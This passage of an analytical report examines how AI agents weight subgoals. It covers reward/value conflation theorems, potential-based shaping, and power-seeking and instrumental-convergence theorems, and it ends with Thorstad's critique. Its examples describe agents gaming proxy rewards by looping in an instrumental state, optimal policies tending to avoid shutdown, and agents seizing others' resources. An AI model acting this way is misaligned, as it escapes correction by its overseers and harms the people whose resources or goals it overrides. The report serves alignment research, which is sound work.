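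The other is that the designers make the proof a root goal. For them it was a subgoal, and they did not want it badly enough to die for it. The AI receives the goal without the context that limited its worth. In a workplace version on LessWrong, a manager pays a bonus for each software bug that workers find and fix, so the programmers and testers cooperate to produce plenty of bugs that are easy to find and fix. No subgoal has come loose from its parents in the workers' plans, because the manager's subgoal was the workers' goal from the start.

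Yudkowsky also lists some smaller causes, such as that a large harm might escape notice because the AI causes it through thousands of tiny decisions, or that the AI might interpret an instruction perversely. Two other causes on his list do involve a subgoal keeping weight that its parent goals no longer give it. The first is delay in passing changes down to subgoals, which leaves some of them out of date. The second is habituation, in which an agent accumulates shortcuts for doing something and then does it in situations where it makes no sense. For example, a programmer asks an AI for the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks. When the programmer asks at 7:13, the AI answers "six-thirteen" because it has formed the habit of starting with "six".

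In an extreme case, an agent has only one root goal, which it can achieve permanently. Once it does, every action has zero desirability. Yudkowsky suggests that the agent might then stop, act at random, or lock on to a subgoal still marked as valid because an update never arrived.

These failures do not worry him much. Stale subgoals and bad habits are mistakes by the agent's own standards, so an agent that understands them will try to prevent them, and more intelligence should make them rarer. He also expects many harmless mistakes of this kind before a catastrophic one. He recommends recording where each shortcut came from, so that the agent can drop it when its purpose disappears. Before any major action, he recommends rechecking the whole path from subgoal to root goal.

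This reply works for an agent that can inspect its own shortcuts and judges them by its root goals. Yudkowsky concedes one exception, habituation in the decisions that change the goal system itself. A bad habit there could alter the standard the agent would use to correct it.

### What several parents change

A subgoal with several parents can still be useful after one of them is dropped. Suppose a household robot has five errands that all need a charged battery, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of being cancelled on a given day. The chance that the owner cancels all five is about 1 in 3,000, so recharging almost always serves at least one errand. If only one errand needed the battery, recharging would lose its purpose one day in five.

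But greater persistence doesn't mean the subgoal has kept more weight than it should. If the five errands are equally valuable and independent, each cancellation removes a fifth of the value of recharging. On average 80 percent of the value remains, the same as for a single errand worth as much as all five together, although the loss varies less with five errands.

A subgoal's chance of survival also depends on whether its parents fail separately. If all five errands are for an owner who may move out, that one move can end them all.

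How much value a subgoal should lose depends on how its parents combine. The first row of the table uses the original kitchen figures. In the other two rows, the drinks or dishes together serve one root goal worth 10. All values exclude the cost of boiling.

| How the parents combine | Value of boiled water at first | After the tea becomes impossible | After the other parent does too |
|---|---|---|---|
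| Tea and pasta count independently | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| A dinner needs both tea and pasta | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Either tea or cocoa is enough | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, boiled water correctly keeps its full value after losing a parent goal, so the robot should go on as before.

Behaviour can also stay the same when the weight has fallen. In the first row, boiling carries a penalty of 3 and the water is still worth 4 without the tea, so the robot boils the kettle either way. To tell whether the weight has fallen, the owner could ask to borrow the kettle for something worth 5. A robot that still planned to make both tea and pasta should refuse, and one that planned to make only pasta should agree.

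A subgoal can persist through thousands of failures without coming loose from its parent goal. Yudkowsky considers an AI that treats curiosity purely as a means to discoveries. Its programmers tell it that exploring succeeds only about once in a thousand tries, but that a success is enormously valuable, and it starts out 98 percent confident in this. After 6,086 failures in a row its confidence is still 10 percent, and it takes 8,483 to bring it down to 1 percent. An observer would think the AI valued exploring for its own sake, but its curiosity still depends on the prediction that exploring leads to discoveries, and enough evidence against that prediction would end it.

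### When an agent stores values

An agent that never recalculates its values behaves differently. Yudkowsky contrasts two designs for an AI that wants to cause a loud noise. The AI has a camera, a microphone and control of a computer monitor, and during a thunderstorm it observes that flashes of light come before loud noises.

In a causal system, the AI forms the hypothesis that flashes cause noise. It starts out 80 percent confident, and if the hypothesis is right, a flash should produce a noise 95 percent of the time. A noise is worth 100, so flashing the monitor has an expected value of 76, before subtracting 1 for the flash itself. The AI flashes the monitor and hears nothing, which lowers its confidence to about 17 percent. Another flash is still worthwhile, so it tries again. After a second failure, its confidence is about 1 percent and the expected value of another flash is below 1,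 so it stops.

The other design spreads desirability along associations, and the desirability then persists. Flashes have occurred together with noise, so flashes become desirable, and the AI keeps flashing the monitor even though no noise ever follows. Yudkowsky calls such desirability "perseverant rather than contingent".

The kitchen robot would have the same fault if it calculated a value of 12 for boiled water once and never updated it. When the owner cancels the tea, the correct value drops to 4, so the robot overvalues the water by 8. When the owner cancels the pasta too, the whole 12 is detached from any goal, but the robot will still boil water in an empty house because 12 is more than the penalty of 3 for boiling it.

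Storing the value causes this, whether or not the subgoal is shared. A stored value for the tea leaves would outlast the goal of making tea, even though the leaves have only that one parent. But sharing makes the error more likely. The chance that a cancellation makes the stored value of recharging wrong on a given day is 20 percent with one errand and 67 percent with five. Sharing also hides the error, because usually some remaining errand makes recharging look reasonable.

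A designer could have the robot store a separate contribution from each parent and delete it once that parent is gone. This works in the original kitchen, where the robot stores 8 for tea and 4 for pasta, and deleting the 8 leaves the correct value of 4. But it fails for the dinner that needs both dishes, because the robot counts the dinner's value twice, storing 10 for each dish, for a path sum of 20. If the tea becomes impossible, so does the dinner, and the water is worth nothing, but deleting the tea's 10 still leaves the water with a value of 10.

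Rechecking the path before acting, as Yudkowsky recommends, also takes more work when a subgoal is shared. If the subgoal has one parent, the robot follows one path up to see whether the goal is still there. If it has several and the robot stops at the first surviving parent, it learns that boiling water still has a use, but not whether that use justifies the effort. To judge that, it has to look at all the parents and how they combine.

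People seem to use a mixture of both designs. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky writes that people rarely lose track of plans they made themselves, but that the mind uses a rather ad hoc system to track its goals. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he says that getting into the car is probably a reflex for someone who drives to work every day, and becomes a subgoal again only when something goes wrong, such as losing the keys. Psychologists test for such reflexes by making a reward worthless and checking whether the person or animal keeps working for it.

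### Constraints that protect other subgoals

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* that agents, by the nature of subgoals, pursue them in ways that avoid harming their other goals. This contrasts with the earlier worry that a subgoal may harm the goals above it. They call subgoals "instrumental goals" and root goals "terminal goals."

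The first example is an agent that cares only about baking one chocolate cake. It doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. It has no cocoa powder, so getting some becomes a subgoal. If it smashes the eggs in its rush to the shop, it has made the cake harder to bake. The subgoal therefore comes with an unstated constraint against making the agent's other subgoals much harder.

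The constraints are broader in their second example, a chef who cares only about the long-term success of a restaurant. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so while baking a cake, the chef should avoid wasting ingredients or breaking tools that any likely order might need. Other chefs work there too, so the chef should put the eggs back where the others will look, or tell them where the eggs are. Wentworth and Lorell think this resembles corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to let people correct it, redirect it or shut it down.

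Clean plates, counter space and money are shared subgoals, useful for almost everything in the restaurant. An agent whose root goal is a single cake might seize as much of them as possible. But a chef who bakes the cake for the restaurant's sake has a reason to leave them available, and to clean a counter for someone else when that is easy. A resource that serves more parent goals matters more to both agents, but for the chef that is a reason to protect other people's access to it.

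Wentworth and Lorell say this reasoning needs nothing extra. The recursively optimal tea routine, which uses the microwave and leaves no hot water for the pasta, suggests otherwise. The full plan contains the constraints, but a routine that pursues one subgoal won't satisfy them unless the program passes them to it, for example as exit values.

One commenter suggests that the cake example works only because the agent has several subgoals and none is important enough to override the others. If so, giving one subgoal too much weight would weaken the protection for the others. A robot that gave boiled water a path sum of 80 when it was worth only 10 might sacrifice a subgoal worth 30 to get it.

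Many different goals depend on the same few resources, so an agent that avoided interfering with those resources would rarely get in anyone's way, whatever its root goal. Wentworth and Lorell ask whether such an agent needs a root goal at all. They suggest building a mind whose highest goals are of the same kind as its subgoals, with constraints that protect the subgoals other agents commonly have. They present this as a research direction and have not formally defined those constraints.

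### Objections and replies

The AI alignment researcher Max Harms agreed that an agent wants its subprocesses to be corrigible, since it has to be able to change or stop them. But he objected that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, and that agents that know they share an end will usually coordinate whether or not their goals are instrumental. He thought the harder problem was to build an AI that keeps acting like someone's limb when it becomes far more powerful than that person. He also thought the restaurant story left out the owner, who steers the chefs towards the common end.

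Harms predicted that an agent without root goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, because these are useful for almost anything. Wentworth replied that the important thing is the constraints the subgoals share. He pictures each subgoal as an optimization problem with limits on what its solution may disturb. The agent might build many batteries, but it would avoid interfering with other plans and would leave the batteries easy for others to use.

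Harms found this clearer and restated it using the example of an AI that builds factories to make paperclips. The AI can protect its root goal by checking whether each action would reduce the number of paperclips in the end, which requires a root goal to check against. Or it can limit itself to local, reversible changes. This is easier when it pursues many subgoals in parallel, because checking every combination of actions takes too much computation.

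He still doubted that limits alone would work, because he thought constraints were usually "either brittle or crippling", meaning that an agent either finds a way around them or can hardly do anything. A corrigible agent avoids both problems by asking its principal, the person it works for, when an action looks unusually hard to reverse, but the agent that Wentworth and Lorell describe may have no principal to ask.

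Other commenters offered counterexamples. In one, a head chef closes the restaurant for renovation, which makes every other chef's subgoals impossible for a while but may help the restaurant succeed. This is only a weak objection, because an agent that weighs subgoals by their marginal value can accept a temporary loss for a larger gain. It does count against a fixed rule never to interfere.

Conflict is a more serious problem because, in policing or war, the subgoal may itself be to stop someone else from achieving their subgoal. A constraint against making other agents' subgoals harder then no longer applies. The argument also applies only to goals that the agent takes into account. One commenter observed that a chef's constraints do little to keep the kitchen livable for cockroaches.

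### Internal prices for shared resources

One participant in the discussion proposed using prices instead of fixed constraints. Suppose a single AI directs a huge number of robots and can't plan all their movements jointly. It could set internal prices for iron ore, robot-hours and everything else, then go through its decisions one at a time, look for changes that make a local profit, and update the prices. If one activity harmed another, for example by producing heat, the AI could create a heat allowance and price that too.

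The mathematics comes from optimization under limits. If $V(b)$ is the most root-goal value the agent can get from an amount $b$ of some resource, the price is the slope

$$\lambda = \frac{dV}{db}$$

The price of a resource is how much the agent would gain from a little more of it. Suppose the kitchen has only enough hot water for one dish, and the water is worth 8 to the tea plan and 4 to the pasta plan. At a price of 5, only the tea plan gets the water. If the owner cancels the tea, no plan takes the water at 5, so the price falls below 4 and the pasta plan gets it. If the owner then cancels the pasta, the price falls to zero. The weight on hot water therefore falls as its parent goals are cancelled, provided that the agent keeps updating the price.

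A second participant in the same discussion answered that such prices exist under two general assumptions. The first is that no agent, or plan inside the AI, prefers less of a good to more. A designer can often arrange this by relabelling goods, for example pricing clean air instead of pollution. The second is that one agent's demand for a good doesn't depend on whether others have it. If people want to join whichever social network everyone else uses, several sets of prices are possible. If a rich buyer wants a handbag only while others don't have it, and a poorer buyer wants it only while the rich one does, the price may never settle.

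The usual proofs also require that the agent can divide resources and activities smoothly, which is often false for a shared achievement. The robot can't boil half a kettle for half the benefit. If there is enough water for both dishes, the two plans don't compete for it. With the old kettle, where boiling costs 9, an equal charge of 4.5 exceeds the pasta's gain, as a Shapley share would, and the tea's gain alone doesn't cover the 9. Charging the tea 6 and the pasta 3 would cover the cost, but the agent can set those charges only if it knows what each dish would gain. Ordinary internal prices therefore work better for resources that parents compete for than for achievements they can share.

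An agent that values a resource by how much a little more or less of it matters can misjudge what it would mean to lose all of it. Harms added that some effects are harder to value than to avoid. An AI whose actions provoke complicated reactions from people might not be able to estimate how much damage to its reputation matters, and might do better to be cautious by default and consider exceptions case by case.

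Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, describe reinforcement learners built along similar lines, which choose actions through an internal market of sub-agents. They propose a version that splits the state of the world into several "goods" so that sub-agents can specialize more.

### Goal graphs without a root

A goal graph with no root goal has to contain a loop. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell tentatively suggested the simplest case, in which an agent wants A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A. For example, a player kills monsters to gain experience and wants experience to get better at killing monsters. The commenter thought that in people such loops always rest on some basic drive, such as a desire for achievement, but that a designer might be able to remove the drive from an artificial mind and keep the loop.

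The rule for passing value down shows what would happen. If A and B each get a fraction $w$ of the other's value and have no other source, then

$$V(A) = w\,V(B) = w^2\,V(A)$$

If $w$ is less than 1, the only solution is zero, and the agent has no reason to do anything. If $w$ is exactly 1, every number is a solution, so A and B can keep whatever value the designer initially gave them. Every goal in the loop has a parent, but no outcome outside the loop justifies its value. The agent would be stable, but no one could correct its goals by changing a higher-level goal.

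### Whether new goals become partly terminal

Some writers reject a sharp distinction between terminal and instrumental goals. They compare goals to genes. Evolution can't easily replace the genes for chlorophyll, because they came early and many later genes now depend on them. They hardly ever change, which can give the false impression that a plant's other genes exist to pass them on. In the same way, people start with a few early values and develop strategies for achieving them. These strategies become fixed and lead to further strategies. On this view, goals differ in how much they influence each other and how hard they are to replace.

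The analogy suggests that a widely shared subgoal should be especially hard to remove, because many plans depend on it. Its weight is deserved while those plans are active, and would become detached only if the subgoal stayed in place after the plans were gone.

Critics of this view asked why an agent would ever create a new goal, since it would compete with all the existing ones. Defenders compared this to hiring. A new employee isn't purely bad for the existing staff, but a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. Similarly, they argued, an agent can't create a goal without making it terminal to some degree. The critics accepted that this may be worthwhile if there is no other way to get the work done. But a program can often compute what to do directly from a goal, at least in small problems, and they saw no reason why larger plans should require new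 terminal goals.

Existing planners support the critics' view that an agent can pursue a subgoal without giving it lasting value of its own. GDP discards each subgoal once it holds, and MAXQ keeps pseudo-rewards out of the parents' values. The defenders' claim is more plausible for agents that learn lasting habits or preferences from pursuing a subgoal, or that receive reward for means as well as ends.

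Human experience doesn't clearly support the stronger claim either. People sometimes come to value work they took up for another reason. But as the critics pointed out, many people do a job for years without growing to love it, and people can love an activity the first time they try it, before it has served any other goal.

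## Theorems on means rewarded as ends and means useful for many ends

An agent can come to be rewarded for means as well as ends in two ways. A designer may add rewards for means to speed up learning, or a program that infers the reward from people's choices may wrongly treat a useful step as something they want in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in some environments, even a small error of this kind leads to the worst possible result.

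Other theorems concern means that are useful for many ends, such as having resources or staying switched on. In most of these theorems, the ends are goals that an agent might have had, whereas the kitchen robot has tea and pasta as goals at the same time.

### Mixing reward with value

Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step over an unlimited time. The true reward $r(s)$ is what a person cares about in state $s$ for its own sake. The value $V_*(s)$ is the total by which the agent's future rewards will exceed the long-run average if it starts in $s$ and acts optimally. The agent learns from a proxy reward, $\hat{r}(s)$. The proxy conflates reward and value to degree $\beta$ if

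$$c\,\hat{r}(s) + k = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta\,V_*(s)$$

for some positive $c$, some $k$, and a $\beta$ above 0 and no greater than 1. The constants $c$ and $k$ only rescale and shift the proxy, which doesn't change how it ranks policies. With $\beta$ near 0 the proxy is almost the true reward, and with $\beta = 1$ it is the value function.

### The three-state example

The example has a common state with a true reward of 0, an instrumental state with −1, and a terminal state with a large reward $M$. In a kitchen, these could be waiting, keeping water on the boil, and serving dinner. The agent has two actions, "move" and "stay":

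- From the common state, "move" leads to the instrumental state with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise the agent remains where it is.
- From the instrumental state, "move" always leads to the terminal state.
- From the terminal state, the agent always returns to the common state.
- "Stay" keeps the agent in the common or the instrumental state for as long as it likes.

Suppose that $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so the agent waits 100 steps on average in the common state. The best policy is to always move, which takes 102 steps per cycle and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 a step. The worst is to stay in the instrumental state forever, which earns −1 a step.

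Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental state a reward of 1. Staying there earns a proxy reward of 1 per step, while the full cycle earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. The agent stays, so its true reward is −1 per step. In the kitchen example, it boils water forever and never serves dinner. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 for the instrumental state has the same effect.

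The next table applies the definition of conflation to the same numbers. It sets the value of the common state to 0, because only differences in value matter.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy with 10 percent conflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Terminal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

The instrumental state is nearly as valuable as the terminal state because an agent that reaches it has done the difficult part and is one step away. A tenth of that value is enough to raise a reward of −1 to 0.96. The proxy reward for the terminal state hardly changes, so a designer who checked only whether the proxy rewards dinner would find nothing wrong.

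In this case, conflation of just over 6 percent is enough to trap the agent. If $M$ is 200 and the average wait is 1,000 steps, 0.6 percent is enough. Theorem 1 shows more generally that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, an agent that maximizes the proxy earns −1 a step if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. In Marklund and colleagues' proof, $M$ above $9/\beta^2$ and $\varepsilon$ below $\beta/3$ are sufficient.

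Geometry explains why such a small amount of conflation matters. Each policy spends some fraction of its time in each of the three states, and these fractions define a point in a triangle whose corners represent spending all the time in one state. The points that policies can reach form a smaller triangle, whose corners are "always common", "always instrumental" and the policy that always moves. This smaller triangle is very flat because no policy can spend more than 1 in 102 steps in the terminal state.

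A reward function corresponds to a direction in this picture, and the best policy is the corner farthest in that direction. The true reward points almost straight at the terminal state. But the top edge of the flat triangle is almost level, so tilting the reward slightly towards the instrumental state makes "always instrumental" the farthest corner.

### How learning from choices produces conflation

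A common way to learn a reward function is to show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, record which clip they prefer, and find the reward function that best explains their choices. This method assumes that people score each clip by adding up its rewards, and that they choose the higher-scoring clip more reliably when the difference in score is larger.

But people also care about where a clip is heading. In lecture notes on the subject, Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot in a grid with treasure in one corner. If neither clip reaches the treasure, the standard model predicts that people will be indifferent, but most would prefer the clip in which the robot gets closer. Marklund and colleagues therefore use a model in which people score a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state:

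$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V_*(s_T)$$

Suppose each pair shows two single steps from the same starting state. The starting state's reward is in both scores and cancels out, so the choice depends only on the difference in value between the two states reached. The program treats this as a difference in reward. Theorem 2 states that, with unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so conflation is complete.

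In the example with $M = 20$, the agent would then earn a proxy reward of 18.6 for every step in the instrumental state, against about 0.38 a step for the full cycle. Theorem 3 states that under these conditions the agent always ends up with −1 a step if

$$M > \frac{1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}{1-\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this means any $M$ above about 1.01. The trip is worthwhile only if the terminal state is worth more than 1, so almost any goal worth pursuing produces the failure.

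Theorem 3 covers only single steps, but Marklund and colleagues expect longer clips to give a mixture of reward and value, which they expect to cause severe misalignment too. Van Roy describes a remedy in which the model is fitted with both terms, so that the program learns reward and value separately. The program needs longer clips or clips that start in different states, because the only true reward in the scores cancels when single steps share a starting state.

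### Where the failure is likely

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation. First, there are states with a high reward that the agent can't visit often. Second, there are states with a high value but a reward well below average that the agent can visit often. If the agent in the example never had to wait in the common state, the cycle would take three steps and earn a proxy reward of 21, or 7 a step, so an instrumental reward of 1 would do no harm.

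They find both properties in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents learned video games from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key needed to complete the level. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect that reward only once, but it can stay at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The agent stayed at the top, where the learned reward was high.

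A hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder starts by having patients resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then builds up to longer periods. If its learned reward includes the short exercises, the therapist may repeat them indefinitely, because a cured patient leaves and brings no more reward.

Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They expect their definition to be too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The result proves that slight conflation can be disastrous, but it does not establish how often this happens.

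### One means to several goals

The three-state example has a single terminal goal. The following extension to several goals is an original derivation. Suppose that one visit to the instrumental state lets the agent achieve several independent goals together in the next step, for a total reward of $S$. The equations are the same as before with $S$ in place of $M$, so the value of the instrumental state, relative to the common state, is

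$$V_*(\text{instrumental}) - V_*(\text{common}) = \frac{S-1}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

Substituting this into the definition of conflation gives the degree above which the agent stays in the instrumental state:

$$\beta_{\min} = \frac{(1+2\varepsilon)(1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon S)}{S(1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2)+2\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the results are:

| What one visit makes possible | Expected reward $S$ | Conflation needed to trap the agent |
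|---|---|---|
| One goal worth 20 | 20 | 6.1% |
| Two goals worth 20 each | 40 | 3.6% |
| Five goals worth 20 each | 100 | 2.0% |
| One goal worth 100 | 100 | 2.0% |
| One of five goals worth 20, picked at random | 20 | 6.1% |

A shared achievement is therefore more vulnerable to conflation, because its value is higher and the same degree of conflation adds more proxy reward. Only the total value matters, so five goals worth 20 each have the same effect as one goal worth 100. The threshold never falls below about 1 percent, however many goals there are, because the reward for leaving the instrumental state grows too.

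Double counting makes the problem worse. Suppose the tea and the pasta are both necessary for one dinner worth 20, and the proxy adds the value term once for each dish. The agent then gets stuck at only 3.1 percent conflation instead of 6.1 percent, even though the dinner is worth no more than before.

Conflation can also produce detached weight, even when there is too little of it to trap the agent. With two independent goals worth 20 each and 3 percent conflation, the proxy reward for hot water is 0.18 a step, and pursuing both goals earns about 0.39. If the owner cancels one goal and the designer deletes its reward, pursuing the other earns just under 0.20, so the agent still serves dinner. If the owner then cancels the second goal, the agent keeps boiling water for 0.18 a step, because nobody deleted the reward for hot water. Its true reward is −1 a step, while doing nothing would earn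 0.

If there had been only one goal from the start, worth 20, the same 3 percent would leave hot water with a proxy reward of −0.41, and the agent would stop when the owner cancelled the goal. Sharing a subgoal between goals can therefore contribute to detachment, although a single goal worth 40 would have the same effect. The cause is again a stored value, which the proxy holds as a reward. This makes the subgoal a root goal for the agent, as in one form of subgoal stomp.

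### Rewarding progress without changing the best policy

Designers have good reason to reward progress, because an agent rewarded only at the end may take a long time to find the reward. Marklund and colleagues describe a bicycle-riding agent that Randløv and Alstrøm built in 1998 and rewarded for moving closer to its goal. It learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting reward on each approach without ever arriving.

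In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a method that avoids this, called potential-based reward shaping. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to each step from $s$ to $s'$ the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The cyclist would gain from approaching the goal but lose the same amount when moving away again. Without discounting, the bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero, so the agent can't profit by going in circles.

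In the three-state example, let the potential of each state be its value, which is 0 for the common state, 18.6 for the instrumental state and 19.8 for the terminal state. The agent gets a bonus of 18.6 for entering the instrumental state, 1.2 for going on to the terminal state, and −19.8 for returning to the common state. Staying in the instrumental state brings no bonus, so it still earns −1 a step, and the full cycle still earns 0.19.

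The conflated reward uses the same values but isn't potential-based. It adds a bonus at every step the agent spends in a valuable state, whereas shaping adds a bonus once, when the value increases, and subtracts it when the value falls. No choice of potential could reproduce the conflated reward, because the agent can stay in either the common or the instrumental state, and without discounting a potential-based bonus is zero for staying in any state.

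Marklund and colleagues also discuss 2024 work by Knox and colleagues on the optimal advantage, which is how much worse an action is than the best action in the same state. In the example, moving has an advantage of 0 and staying in the instrumental state has an advantage of −1.19. An agent that uses the exact advantage as its reward still learns the best policy, because the advantage equals the true reward minus a constant, plus a potential-based bonus with value as the potential. However, Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly in several test environments when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

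Shaping has the same practical weakness if a program has to infer the bonus from people's choices, because small errors may not cancel around a loop. If the designer writes the potential by hand, the errors cancel automatically, even when the potential is a bad guess.

### Resources as a means to any end

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same means. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that most highly capable AI systems would try to preserve themselves and acquire resources, and Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012. Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned part of it into theorems in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016).

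Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent allocates resources to regions and takes one action in each. Resources determine which actions are available, and some actions produce more resources. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and maximizes the sum. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that returns all the resources it uses and at some point yields extra ones. Building solar panels is an example because the panels eventually return the energy used to build them.

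Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems:

1. If the agent doesn't care about a region and a cheap lunch there fits in with an optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from that region.
2. If those resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without any outside resources, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
3. The same is true if the agent does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

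For example, suppose that the kitchen robot's only fuel is the wood in the owner's garden fence, and that burning it would allow a tea and pasta dinner with a net value of 9. The robot burns the fence if it doesn't care about the garden, or if the state of the garden matters to it by at most 5. If losing the fence matters by 15, the third theorem doesn't apply and the robot leaves the fence alone.

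The 9 is the marginal value of the wood, so in the theorems the agent gives the resource only as much weight as its goals justify. The danger comes from what those goals leave out.

An agent may change a region even if it cares about it, as a toy model called the Bit Universe illustrates. Each region is a row of bits that are 0, 1 or X. The agent can gain a unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns that bit into an X, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it doesn't care about a region, and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns all of that region's bits or all but one. If it does care, it leaves at most one 0 there. Either way, people living in the region who wanted a particular pattern of bits would probably lose it.

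Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is practically omniscient and stands outside the world it acts on. A real system may not find the strategies that the theorems describe.

### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, keep the environment fixed and vary the reward function. They define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve different goals from there:

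$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest return the agent can expect from state $s$ under $R$. The formula subtracts the reward of the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite.

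Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its POWER is the average of one such number, 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one, and the average of the larger of two random numbers is 2/3. With three states, it is 3/4. Each further option adds less, and the total never exceeds 1. So POWER avoids the repeated counting of the same value that can occur in a path sum.

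To avoid depending on one distribution, Turner and colleagues count how often a result holds when they shuffle the rewards among the states. Suppose an agent cares only about its final state, which can be shut down or either of two working states. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these three states. Shutting down is best in two of them and staying on in the other four.

Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, with the states relabelled, the first action is optimal for at least as many shuffled reward functions as the second. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward also tends to avoid ending up in any one state. Designers often model shutdown as a single state with no exit, so such agents tend to avoid it. A follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable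 Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the guaranteed minimum share of shuffled reward functions in one toy environment from half to three quarters.

These results apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also give an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. POWER is an average over reward functions, so large gains under a few of them can raise it even when there is no gain under most.

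### Possible goals and actual goals

"Useful for many goals" can mean two different things. Suppose that five errands worth 10 each need a charged battery, and a sixth, also worth 10, doesn't. A charged battery is then useful for five of the six goals that the robot might have. What it is worth depends on which goals the robot does have:

- If the owner wants the first five errands done, it is worth 50.
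- If the owner will ask for one of the six at random, it is worth 5/6 × 10, or about 8.3.
- If the owner wants only the sixth, it is worth nothing.

Turner and colleagues' theorems count possible reward functions. A robot whose only errand requires no battery gains nothing from the fact that robots with other errands would need one. The theorems therefore support predictions about an agent whose goals the observer doesn't know, but they don't imply that an agent gives a subgoal more weight for each goal the subgoal could serve.

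Reward learning could connect the two senses. In a variation on the three-state example devised for this report, five people each want a different dish worth 20, and every dish needs hot water. A program learns a reward from each person, with 10 percent conflation, and averages the five. The average reward for each dish is about 4, because only one person values it. The average for hot water stays at 0.96, because all five learned rewards give it that value. Averaging therefore reduces the reward for the ends but not for the shared means, although in this example it lowers the conflation needed to trap the agent only from 6.1 to 5.3 percent.

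### Thorstad's critique

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) separates three claims about instrumental convergence that are often conflated. The weakest is that certain means would help to achieve many goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue those means, and the strongest is that they will do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens human survival requires the strongest claim.

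The step from the first claim to the second is doubtful because agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. In the battery example, suppose the robot can charge only by unplugging the owner's freezer, which would do damage worth 80. A robot that correctly values the charge at 50 leaves the freezer on. If double counting raised the value of the charge to 100, the robot would unplug it. Other goals therefore restrain an agent's pursuit of a widely useful subgoal only if the agent's weights are roughly right.

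Thorstad also argues that the theorems don't prove the strongest claim. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve goals, and an agent might use that ability to benefit humanity. Keeping options open doesn't obviously require disempowering people either. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who points out that disempowering people could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

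Another objection is that the share of shuffled reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown is not the probability that a trained agent will avoid it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates more permutations in which he would harm her, without making him any more likely to do so.

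Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that designers try to specify good rewards, so some permutations are more likely than others, but add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The concern is reasonable, but the theorems don't establish how hard finding such a function is.

Thorstad uses a "Dreamland" example to criticize how the theorems count states. A designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In each state, for example, the agent might count a different number of sheep. If Dreamland has ten states in which the agent could settle and the rest of the world has three, most shuffled reward functions favour Dreamland. Either agents would go there, which gives designers an easy fix, or they would recognize that the Dreamland states are all much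 alike. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, so the argument that it will avoid shutdown loses its support.

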